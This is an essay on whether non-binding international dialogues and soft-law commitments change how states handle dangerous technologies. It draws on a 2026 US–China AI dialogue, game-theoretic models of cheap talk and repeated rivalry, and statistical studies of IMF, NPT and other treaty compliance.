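# Do non-binding dialogue forums change how states behave on dangerous technologies?

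## What counts as a non-binding forum, and what would count as change

In September 2026, during Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the White House and the Chinese State Council. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but both versions promise an exchange of views. Neither government agreed to accept inspections or a court's jurisdiction.

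Governments have long handled dangerous technologies partly through non-binding arrangements. Scientists from rival countries have met to discuss nuclear weapons since the 1950s. Exporters of nuclear equipment have coordinated their sales rules since the 1970s, and in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 thirty-five states promised, among other things, to warn one another of large military manoeuvres. No court can enforce these arrangements. Supporters credit such forums with making rivals more predictable and treaties easier to reach. Sceptics reply that states promise only what they already meant to do, and drop the promise once it becomes burdensome. The dispute is about whether governments that met and signed then handled their weapons, exports or experiments differently than they otherwise would have.

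### Binding and non-binding commitments

A commitment between governments is legally binding if they intended it to be. The US State Department's regulation, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), applies this test and also requires that the parties intend international law to govern the commitment. It excludes texts that carry only "political or moral weight", such as the Helsinki Final Act. A document's title is weak evidence, since a memorandum of understanding may be binding or non-binding, and even a spoken arrangement can bind. Vague wording usually indicates that the parties did not intend to be bound. The Department's example is a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", which gives no standard for judging performance. A promise to exchange views on risks and benefits is not much more specific.

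A non-binding commitment, which diplomats also call politically binding, is a promise between governments that creates no obligation under international law. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet warships operating near each other, is binding. It can therefore serve only as a comparison, though it often comes up in discussions of informal restraint.

Many treaties are legally binding but provide no court to enforce them. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) defines law as hard when its obligations are precise and legally binding and the parties have delegated authority over them to a third party. Law is softer when any of these is weaker, so a binding but vaguely worded treaty is already partly soft. In a narrower sense, soft law means written rules that states agree to follow without making them legally enforceable.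 One example is the export guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that sell nuclear equipment. Each member applies them through its own licensing system.

The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies international law, is still working out how the law treats non-binding agreements. In June 2026, the chair of its drafting committee presented five provisional draft conclusions (Fife, 2026). Mathias Forteau, who leads the project, holds that non-binding agreements may still have some legal effect, in a passage quoted by the Russian legal research centre ICLRC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*, such instruments do not change existing legal authority under American law, but they may carry significant moral and political incentives to comply.

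Governments like non-binding instruments partly because they are quick to make. The United States told the Commission in 2025 that they allow it to make political commitments "with minimal procedural or other requirements" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, 2026). A US president can make one without a Senate vote. This ease makes their influence harder to measure, because an observer can infer little from a signature that took little effort to give.

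### Forums, tracks and confidence-building

A dialogue forum is a recurring meeting held mainly for discussion, whether or not it produces a text. One example is the ASEAN Regional Forum, where foreign ministers from Southeast Asia and the wider Asia-Pacific discuss security every year. Attending it creates no legal duty to disarm or to refrain from anything.

Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that runs its own dialogues, gives the usual scheme. In Track I, officials speak for their governments, as at the United Nations or in the US–China AI Dialogue. In Track 1.5, officials and private experts meet less formally, and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) explains that the officials take part in an unofficial capacity. From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese officers, officials and scholars discussed nuclear weapons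 this way in the China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which bound neither government. In Track II, only private experts attend. Talks can move from one track to another. The Oslo contacts between Israelis and Palestinians began as unofficial, non-binding talks and ended as official negotiations that produced the 1993 accords.

A forum does not necessarily achieve more when its participants are closer to power, according to *Track 2 Dialogues*, a review of the evidence for USIP by Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023). The review cites Herman Kraft's "autonomy dilemma", in which participants with close official ties gain influence and privileged information but lose some of their freedom to think critically.

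A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that makes a state's intentions easier to read without limiting its weapons, such as giving advance notice of an exercise. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) traces the term to Cold War efforts to reduce the fear of attack between East and West. A measure can count as a CBM whether or not it is legally binding. The OSCE's examples include the Open Skies Treaty, a binding agreement on observation flights over other members' territory, and West German chancellor Willy Brandt's spontaneous kneeling at the Warsaw Ghetto memorial in 1970. In the OSCE's view, CBMs will not change a balance of power and are unlikely to affect the parties' core interests.

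States sometimes restrain themselves without even a joint text. In a reciprocal unilateral measure, one side takes a step alone and invites the other to match it, with no signed agreement. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev did this in the autumn of 1991, when each announced cuts in short-range nuclear weapons. An incident channel, a line for warning another government of a dangerous event, does need agreement because someone on the other side has to answer. Washington and Beijing promised one in September, though Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would report.

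### A ladder of outcomes

Whether a forum worked depends heavily on what people count as success, and Fisher and colleagues conclude that this can differ among the groups involved in a dialogue. Many dialogues do not aim to influence policy. In a survey of more than 100 USIP-funded projects, over 30 per cent set out to produce proposals for official use, and more than half set out to improve relations between participants.

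For dangerous technologies, it helps to order outcomes by how much the state has to do or give up. The table uses one example throughout, a promise to give neighbours advance notice of large military exercises.

| Rung | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attendance | Sends delegates | Officials come to the yearly meeting |
| 2. Agreed words | Signs or endorses a text, or changes its language | The government promises to give notice |
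| 3. Paperwork done | Files reports, names contacts, writes the promise into procedure | An office sends out the forms on time |
| 4. Conduct changed at little cost | Acts differently but gives up little | The army announces an exercise that satellites would have revealed anyway |
| 5. Conduct changed against immediate interest | Gives up something it wanted at the time | The army shrinks an exercise, or lets foreign observers watch one it would rather hide |

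Behavioural change means a state does something it would not have done without the forum. Attending a forum or signing its statement does not count, however warm the wording. After a further meeting in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Xi and President Donald Trump had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement stays on the second rung until one of the two militaries changes a system or procedure because of it.

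The third rung is harder to classify. Filing a report is an action, and sometimes a necessary one, since a hotline is useless without a named contact at each end. But a ministry can file reports for years without the army changing what it does. Clear behavioural change starts at the fourth rung, and it counts only if the forum caused it.

The rungs rank changes by how much a state gives up, which is not the same as how much they matter. A telephone call requires almost no sacrifice and may stop a war. But when a state gives up something it plainly wanted, as on the fifth rung, it is easier to rule out that it would have done so anyway. Even then, the forum may not be the cause, since sanctions or an empty treasury can have the same effect.

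### Why influence is hard to prove

A forum changed a state's conduct if the state would have acted differently without it. Researchers cannot observe what the state would have done, which they call the counterfactual. They usually estimate it from states that stayed outside the forum or from the same state's earlier behaviour, and both methods can give misleading results.

Suppose 100 states could export a certain missile part, and 50 of them sign a pledge not to. Ten years later, 45 of the signatories (90 per cent) have refrained from exporting it, compared with 20 of the other 50 states (40 per cent), a gap of 50 points. Now suppose that 42 of the signatories never planned to export the part, and that the other eight would have done so without the pledge. Then 84 per cent of the signatories would have refrained anyway. The pledge changed the conduct of three states, which accounts for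 6 points of the gap, and the other 44 points reflect which states chose to sign.

This is a selection effect. States join forums or sign commitments that match what they already meant to do, so their compliance is weak evidence that the forum or commitment influenced them. Selection can also hide influence. Rivals who fear a clash have the most reason to install a hotline, so a simple comparison with calmer pairs of states would make hotlines look useless or even harmful.

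Comparing a state with its own past avoids that problem but introduces another, because a thaw between rivals can cause both the talks and the restraint. Leaders who want calmer relations may open a dialogue and postpone a provocative weapons test at the same time. In work on Southeast Asia reviewed by Fisher and colleagues, David Capie argues that ideas from unofficial talks are most likely to reach policy in times of change, when decision makers are already looking for new ones. Dialogue may work under those conditions, or the conditions might have produced the change without it.

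Secrecy adds to these problems, because states conceal weapons programmes and outsiders may see neither cheating nor quiet restraint. Sometimes outsiders cannot see the promise either. In 2022 Congress required the State Department to report significant non-binding instruments as well as binding agreements, after the Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained that it could see less and less of what the executive was promising abroad. But as the Congressional Research Service explains, the law exempts any non-binding instrument that rests on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and some legal scholars suspect that the exemption covers many instruments. Those bodies are the most likely to make promises about dangerous technologies. The published reports also begin only in October 2023, so researchers cannot use them to count earlier promises.

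Outsiders are more likely to hear about dialogues that succeeded. Oslo is a stock example of unofficial diplomacy, used by both NTI and USIP. Talks that failed had no signing ceremony, and fewer historians have studied them. The people who write about a dialogue are also often the ones who ran it. NTI credits its own Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear security with ideas that governments adopted at the Nuclear Security Summits, a series of leaders' meetings that ended in 2016. It may well be right, but an organiser is poorly placed to judge what governments would have adopted without its help.

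### What each kind of evidence can and cannot show

In theory, whether a promise without penalties should matter depends largely on whether each side would keep to restraint if it trusted the other (an assurance problem) or would gain by cheating whatever the other did (a prisoner's dilemma). Theorists can't tell from their models which of these problems governments actually face.

Statistical researchers can compare dozens or hundreds of agreements and find patterns that no single case would reveal. They can adjust for things they can measure, such as a state's wealth or alliances, but the private intentions that drive selection into agreements are much harder to measure. There are also few agreements on any one dangerous technology, so a broad average may mostly reflect trade or environmental pacts.

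Experimenters avoid selection by randomly choosing who makes a promise or joins a dialogue, but their subjects are rarely cabinets deciding about weapons. Even for dialogue between hostile communities, the main subject of the review by Fisher and colleagues, randomised trials are scarce, and researchers disagree on whether changes of attitude last. Some found that the gains reversed after participants went home, especially where the conflict continued. In one experiment in the review, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren found that contact between members of religious groups in conflict had little effect on prejudice but made participants more generous and less discriminatory. Attitudes and conduct can therefore change separately, so a survey of how far delegates trust one another is a poor measure of what their governments do.

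Historians can best judge what a state would have done without the talks when the archives are good, because minutes and memoranda sometimes record what officials planned beforehand and why they changed course. But archives open late, and often on only one side. Most of the evidence on whether dialogue reaches policy consists of single case studies, which cannot show how often the same thing happens elsewhere. Comparing a few similar cases helps somewhat. Esra Cuhadar studied four unofficial Israeli–Palestinian processes, chosen to keep the conflict and the method of dialogue the same, and found that ideas fared badly when they reached decision makers on only one side.

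The simplest evidence of change, and the closest to what people care about, is the number of incidents, such as collisions, missile tests or computer network intrusions, before and after an agreement. But other things change in the same year, so the agreement may not be the cause of a drop. A new reporting rule can even raise the number of recorded incidents while the true number falls. A drop is most persuasive when the counting method stayed the same, the drop came soon after the agreement, and similar incidents that the agreement did not cover continued as before.

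## What theory predicts about talk without enforcement

Economists call a message cheap talk if it has no direct effect on anyone's payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked by the listener. Most of what governments tell each other in a dialogue forum comes close to this. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can still matter. Listeners act on what they hear, and their actions affect payoffs. Whether they should believe a message depends on what the speaker would gain by lying.

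### When a costless message is believable

Farrell and Rabin start with a worker whose employer does not know whether she is able enough for a demanding job. If she would enjoy the job only if able, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer learns nothing. Often she would like to exaggerate a little. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that talk can still convey rough information then, but that it has to become vaguer as the two sides' interests diverge. Vague diplomatic statements may therefore be the most that two rivals can credibly make to each other.

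The same reasoning applies to an incident channel. A government whose drone strays over a border wants its neighbour to know that it was an accident, but a government probing the neighbour's air defences would also say it was an accident. A warning that helps the listener defend itself is easier to believe, because a government that had released malicious software on purpose would be unlikely to ask its rival to block it.

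Promises about future conduct raise a further problem because the speaker can still change course, so Farrell and Rabin apply two tests. A promise is self-committing if the speaker will want to keep it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if only a speaker who means to keep it would want the listener to believe it.

### Two games with numbers

Suppose two rival governments each decide whether to hold back a dangerous technology or race ahead with it, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one government's payoffs in two games, which differ in only one number. The rival's payoffs are the mirror image.

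| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 in the assurance game, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

In the assurance game, each government prefers mutual restraint to everything else but does worst if it restrains alone. Illustrative payoffs are 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. If a government assigns probability p to its rival's restraint, restraining is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

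A government that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back will therefore race, because its expected payoff is 2.5 from racing and 2 from restraint, even though both governments would prefer that neither raced. If a meeting raises its confidence that the rival will hold back to 70 per cent, its expected payoff is 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, so it holds back. The meeting has changed its conduct without a penalty or a change in what it wants.

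The game theorist Robert Aumann objected to this. A promise to restrain is self-committing here, since a government that expects its rival to restrain gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing. But it is not self-signalling, because a government that plans to race also wants its rival to restrain, which would give it 3 instead of 2. Aumann concluded that the listener should ignore the promise. Farrell and Rabin take the objection seriously but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. Their view looks more plausible for these numbers, because lying benefits only a government that has already decided to race, and a government confident of being believed would have no reason to race.

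In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff is 5 for racing alone, 4 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for restraining alone. If the rival restrains with probability p, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and restraint is worth 4p. Racing is therefore better by 2 − p, which ranges from 1 if the rival is certain to restrain to 2 if it is certain to race. A promise of restraint fails both tests, and a government that believed its rival's promise would still race, so talk changes nothing in a single round.

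### Repetition and late detection

Rivals usually face this choice repeatedly, so they can punish cheating. Suppose each restrains until it sees the other race, then races for ever. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next period relative to the present one, so δ = 0.9 means a payoff next year counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff now. The weight is lower if leaders are impatient or expect the rivalry to end soon.

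Permanent restraint is worth 4 + 4δ + 4δ² and so on, which adds up to 4/(1 − δ). A government that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later period, or 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

4 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 2δ, or 4 ≥ 5 − 3δ, and so δ ≥ 1/3.

This assumes that the rival notices cheating at once. If the rival takes four periods to notice, the cheating government collects 5 in each of them before punishment starts. The condition becomes 4 ≥ 5(1 − δ⁴) + 2δ⁴, so δ⁴ ≥ 1/3 and δ must be at least about 0.76. With a lag of eight periods, δ must be at least about 0.87. A government with a weight of 0.5 would show restraint if its rival noticed every breach at once, but would cheat if noticing took two periods.

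A forum can shorten the lag in detecting cheating, for example through visits or exchanges of data, provided that a cheat cannot easily fake them. It can also help both sides adopt the plan of restraint, which they may not do otherwise because permanent racing is stable too. With δ = 0.5 and immediate detection, a government choosing between the two plans gets 8 in total if both restrain, 2 if it alone starts with restraint, 7 if it alone races and 4 if both race. Restraint is the better choice if the government is more than two-thirds sure that the other side will also restrain, the same threshold as in the assurance game. Talk can matter here because repetition has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem.

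Punishment also limits how much governments can promise each other. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, used a similar model in which tariffs start at 100 per cent and the weight is 0.95. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal.

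### Why governments choose promises they can break

Guzman, a legal scholar, finds it puzzling that governments often leave courts and monitoring out of their agreements if credibility is so valuable. Abbott and Snidal answer that softer arrangements are easier to reach, require governments to give up less sovereignty, and help states with different interests to compromise. Most importantly, when governments do not know how a technology will develop, they may prefer an incomplete agreement that they can tighten as they learn, even if a complete one would take no effort to write.

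Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, puts more weight on governments' wish to avoid visibly staking their reputation on keeping their word, as they do when they sign a treaty. Informal agreements spare leaders that pledge and make it easier to back out later. They can deal with matters as grave as those in any treaty, as when Washington and Moscow informally settled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

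Lipson's example of SALT II, a US–Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States never ratified, shows the strength and weakness of such promises. Ronald Reagan complained that the agreement "simply legitimizes an arms race", but his administration said from 1981 that it would not undercut it if the Soviets reciprocated. Reagan repeated the commitment in June 1985 while accusing the Soviets of violations. The promise outlasted a change of president, but its terms let the United States drop it whenever it judged that the Soviets had cheated.

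Flexible wording can also make states' expectations of each other less accurate. This happened with the Basic Principles Agreement, a non-binding statement on how the superpowers should behave that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1972. According to Lipson, it wrongly suggested that Washington accepted the Soviet view of competition in other regions. The political scientist Alexander George called it a "pseudoagreement".

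### Talk that changes what governments want

The games above take payoffs as fixed. *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas 1992) describes how experts can change them. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Governments turn to them when they do not understand a technical process or the likely results of acting on it. The experts explain the problem and propose remedies, and some move into ministries and international secretariats, where their views become routine. If they convinced a government that racing alone was riskier than it had thought, the payoff it expected from racing alone might fall from 5 to 3, and a prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

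Haas concludes that the distribution of power still limits expert influence. In the same collection, John Ikenberry found that economists planning the post-war settlement could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that researchers had mostly applied the concept of epistemic communities to groups of scientists and had relied on single cases.

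Persuasion need not depend on technical knowledge. Thomas Risse (2000), in *"Let's Argue!"*, distinguishes bargaining, in which negotiators trade threats and offers, from arguing, in which they are willing to change their minds. Arguing is easier when participants share some common understandings and can set rank aside. Alastair Iain Johnston (2008), in *Social States*, draws on China's conduct in security institutions to separate persuasion from social influence, in which a government conforms to win praise or avoid embarrassment without changing its mind. Such conformity should fade once the audience is gone, whereas a persuaded government should keep behaving in the new way. Persuasion should also be easier when officials are new to a subject and have few fixed views on it.

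Even if negotiators are persuaded, their ministries may not be. This is a serious weakness of the persuasion account when applied to weapons, because the people who attend forums seldom control the programmes they discuss.

### Promises that become costly to break

Citizens can penalize their government for breaking an agreement even when the text sets no penalty. Beth Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that binding human rights treaties work largely through domestic groups, who use them to set agendas, bring lawsuits and organise. Daniel Thomas made a related argument in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) about how dissidents and their Western supporters used the non-binding Helsinki Final Act. The Act gave critics something to quote, since it ran to sixty printed pages and leaders had signed a statement of their determination to act on it (Schachter, *Twilight Existence of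 Nonbinding International Agreements*, 1977).

Suppose that in the single-round prisoner's dilemma a government loses 1.5 at home if it breaks its promise. Racing then yields 3.5 if the rival restrains itself and 0.5 if the rival races too. Restraint becomes worthwhile once the government is at least 50 per cent sure that its rival will restrain itself. If critics excuse a government that races only because its rival does, it must be at least 80 per cent sure. With a penalty of less than 1, racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does. Citizens must also be able to find out about the breach and dare to complain, and both are difficult when the military work is secret. If only one of the two governments faces such critics, its rival remains as tempted to race as before.

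A government can also make its promise believable by accepting a loss or risk first. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) finds that trustworthy governments can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Accepting a loss is not enough by itself. If a gesture convinces the rival to restrain, an honest government with the assurance payoffs gains 2 by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint, while a cheat with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs gains 3 by racing alone. The cheat would therefore accept any loss that the honest government would accept.

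The step has to hurt a cheat more than an honest government. Scrapping weapons useful for surprise attack might lower the payoff by 1 for a government with no such plans and by 4 for one that has them. The honest government ends up with 3, better than the 2 it gets from mutual racing, while the cheat would end up with 1, so it keeps its weapons. Kydd applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Scholars disagree about how often such signals exist. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, describe one camp that thinks states must always assume the worst and another that thinks well-meaning states can find a signal that sacrifices enough to be credible without being too risky to send.

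In the model in *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, firms rather than leaders bear the cost that makes talk credible. Firms make expensive changes because they expect two countries to cooperate, and leaders who genuinely want cooperation can then reveal this by announcing it. The mechanism probably fits trade better than weapons, because few private investors have reason to invest in the expectation of arms cooperation.

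### The case that talk changes little

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) makes the realist case that states in a world without a central authority cannot be sure of one another's intentions, so they compete for power. They care about relative gains (who gains more) as well as their own gains, and they fear cheating, above all in military matters, where a hidden advance could bring a decisive defeat. He argues that states do cooperate, as in Cold War arms control, but on terms that roughly match the balance of power. In his view, institutions reflect that balance and have little influence of their own.

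Concern about relative gains can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each government subtracts a fraction f of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 4f to each, while racing alone is still worth 3 because the rival gets 0. Once f exceeds one quarter, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, even though the technology and its dangers are the same. Two governments that see AI mainly as a contest for supremacy could be in this position.

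Keohane and Martin (1995) replied by asking why major states would spend resources on institutions if institutions did not matter. Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer a more hopeful theory. That explanation seems weak, but the spending does not prove that institutions restrain states either, since a government may value a forum as a place to watch a rival or recruit allies. In *The Outsiders*, Goddard argues that membership in institutions did not restrain China and Russia and even helped them challenge the existing order, although it influenced how they challenged it.

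Downs and colleagues accept that states usually keep their agreements but doubt that this shows much. They compare such states to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. This is the selection effect again. The relevant measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. SALT II, for example, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

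Their opponents, led by the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, regard most violations as the result of unclear rules or weak administration, which governments should fix by discussion. They argue that openness deters the rest, because a state that expects discovery gains less from cheating. Downs and colleagues counter with the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which was binding. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically. Detection matters only if somebody is prepared to react to it, and American officials missed most of the Japanese violations and did little about those they knew of.

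The binding arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because they required deep cuts but had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so the cuts may have been close to what Moscow would have done anyway. That may be right, but it makes their argument hard to refute, since any deep agreement can be explained away by saying that interests had changed. They also concede that their argument fails if states seldom face prisoner's dilemmas, so the dispute depends on how often states do.

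### What each account predicts

Nearly every theory is compatible with a government signing a text and then behaving well. The theories make different predictions about when restraint will fail, which governments will change first and how long the change will last.

| Account | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk in an assurance problem | Restraint follows soon after credible assurances, and neither side exploits the other's | A government races once it is confident that its rival will restrain |
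| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Restraint lasts where rivals can see breaches quickly and retaliate | Restraint lasts for years where cheating is profitable and nobody could see it |
| Soft law | Governments start with loose texts when facts are uncertain and tighten them as they learn | Texts stay loose long after the uncertainty has gone |
| Expert communities | Governments with well-placed experts in the network adopt the shared policy earlier than those without | Governments adopt it at the same time with or without such experts |
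| Persuasion | Officials defend the new position in private papers at home, and conduct lasts when the audience has gone | Only public language changes |
| Domestic pressure | Change follows campaigns that cite the text, mainly where citizens can organise and see the conduct | Change is as common where nobody can complain |
| Costly signals | Rivals respond to sacrifices that a cheat would avoid, and largely ignore statements | Statements alone bring the same response |
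| Realism | Conduct follows shifts in power, and strong states drop rules that no longer suit them | Strong states accept lasting losses relative to rivals in order to keep a rule |
| Easy commitments | Governments keep undemanding promises and avoid or break demanding ones that carry no penalty | Governments keep demanding promises without penalties while their other interests stay the same |

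## Statistical studies of many agreements

If Downs and colleagues are right that states mostly promise what they would have done anyway, a treaty's apparent effect should shrink once researchers account for why governments joined. Researchers can check this when they have many states, long records and conduct that is easy to observe. Studies of weapons rarely have all three, so the most closely argued test concerns foreign exchange.

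### One monetary rule, several answers

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, invites its members to accept Article VIII of its founding treaty. By accepting, a government promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, for example by stopping importers from buying dollars to pay foreign suppliers. The promise is legally binding and a government cannot formally withdraw it, but the IMF does not directly reward members for accepting or punish them for refusing.

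Beth Simmons, in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), studied up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997, adjusting for economic conditions, and concluded that the promise not to restrict payments restrained governments. Von Stein, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), used the same data but also allowed for unmeasured reasons for signing, and concluded that the promise did little by itself. Simmons and Hopkins replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), using a method that pairs signatories with similar non-signatories. The table shows how much signing lowered the chance that a government would restrict payments.

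| Method | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Raw comparison (signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, other members in 76 per cent) | 50 |
| Adjusting for measured conditions | Up to 27 |
| Also allowing for unmeasured reasons for signing | 13 in the first year after a government lifted its restrictions, then almost nothing |
| Pairing similar countries | 18 in the year of signing, 24 in the year after |

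Timing is important to von Stein's case. Among countries that eventually signed, the share restricting payments fell from 70 per cent to 31 per cent, starting about four years before they signed. In those four years their conduct was statistically indistinguishable from that of existing signatories. This was partly because the IMF pressed members to remove restrictions and usually urged them to sign only afterwards.

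Some causes of signing, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets, are not in any dataset, so ordinary methods attribute their effects to the treaty. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: whether a country signs, whether a signatory restricts payments and whether a non-signatory does. The equations allow the unmeasured causes of signing to be correlated with the unmeasured causes of restriction. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, meaning that governments more likely to sign than the measured causes predicted also tended to be less likely to restrict payments than predicted. Selection of this kind accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect that the ordinary method attributed to the treaty.

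Simmons and Hopkins raise a conceptual objection and a statistical one. The conceptual objection is that a treaty can both screen out governments that do not mean to comply and restrain those that join, so evidence of screening does not disprove restraint. A government might also improve its policies before signing because it expects to be embarrassed if it signs and then breaks its word, and the early improvement would then be part of the treaty's effect. Von Stein had considered this and doubted it, because restrictions became more common again after the year of signature, which a government worried about its reputation should have avoided.

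The statistical objection is stronger. One of von Stein's variables marked the years after signing and so predicted signature perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable. Simmons and Hopkins also reran the model assuming that unmeasured causes had no effect. The estimated first-year effect rose only from 10 to 14 points, so most of the fall from 27 came from other choices, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restrictions.

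For their own estimate, they tried to match 66 countries that signed during the period with 1,634 six-year stretches in which a country did not sign. They found close matches for 42 to 47 of the signers, with matching records of restriction over the previous four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. They also balanced the pairs on signs of political will, such as membership of the main trade agreement. Matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, and with so few pairs the margin of error is wide: the effect in the year after signing could plausibly be between 4 and 43 points.

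Researchers in this case had three decades of public data on a visible policy, yet their estimates ranged from almost no lasting effect to about 24 points. Von Stein also suggests that the IMF's main contribution was to encourage the conditions in which governments liberalise, before and after they signed. If so, the yearly consultations in which the IMF pressed members to remove restrictions may have mattered more than the legal promise. Researchers cannot confirm this from the same data, because the IMF consults its members generally, so there is no obvious comparison group.

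### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu listed thirteen statistical studies of whether the treaty worked, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Six found less proliferation among members, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

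In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to reduce the selection problem by matching. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similarly likely to ratify. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

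The figures depend on a small number of secret programmes. Historians disagree about when some of them began and ended, and CSIS notes that recoding a few cases can change a study's conclusions. Selection is a more serious problem because governments that want the bomb have reason to appear uninterested, so matching countries on visible characteristics may pair those whose private plans were quite different. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse their finding, but a leader's wish for nuclear weapons could well have an effect that large.

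Even if their estimate is roughly right, it concerns a treaty backed by more than promises. NPT members accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and some governments have been ready to back the treaty with sanctions or force. The estimate therefore doesn't show that a forum offering only discussion would have the same effect.

### Pooling more than 200 studies

*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, combines evaluations of many treaties. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 reported enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?*.

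The team found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but found no significant intended effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs or security. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, their published protocol, had announced comparisons by policy area and enforcement mechanism in advance, so they probably didn't just search the results for a striking pattern.

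To combine outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Z depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Suppose two treaties each improve conduct by 2 percentage points. If 500 observations give a standard error of 2 points, Z is 1 and the improvement could easily be due to chance. With 50,000 similar observations, the standard error falls to 0.2, Z rises to 10 and the same improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. Trade economists often have records for thousands of pairs of countries over many years, while researchers on security treaties have far fewer. Some of the gap between policy areas may therefore reflect the amount of data.

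Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures had no measurable benefit. This fits Downs and colleagues' view that detection matters only if somebody reacts to it. However, states choose which treaties to equip with penalties, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply, so the finding supports enforcement less firmly than it would if penalties had been assigned at random.

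Treaties negotiated in small groups (Poirier mentions fewer than about five countries) also tended to have larger effects. Poirier suggests that members of small groups may feel more accountable or may have agreed from the start. The second possibility is another form of selection.

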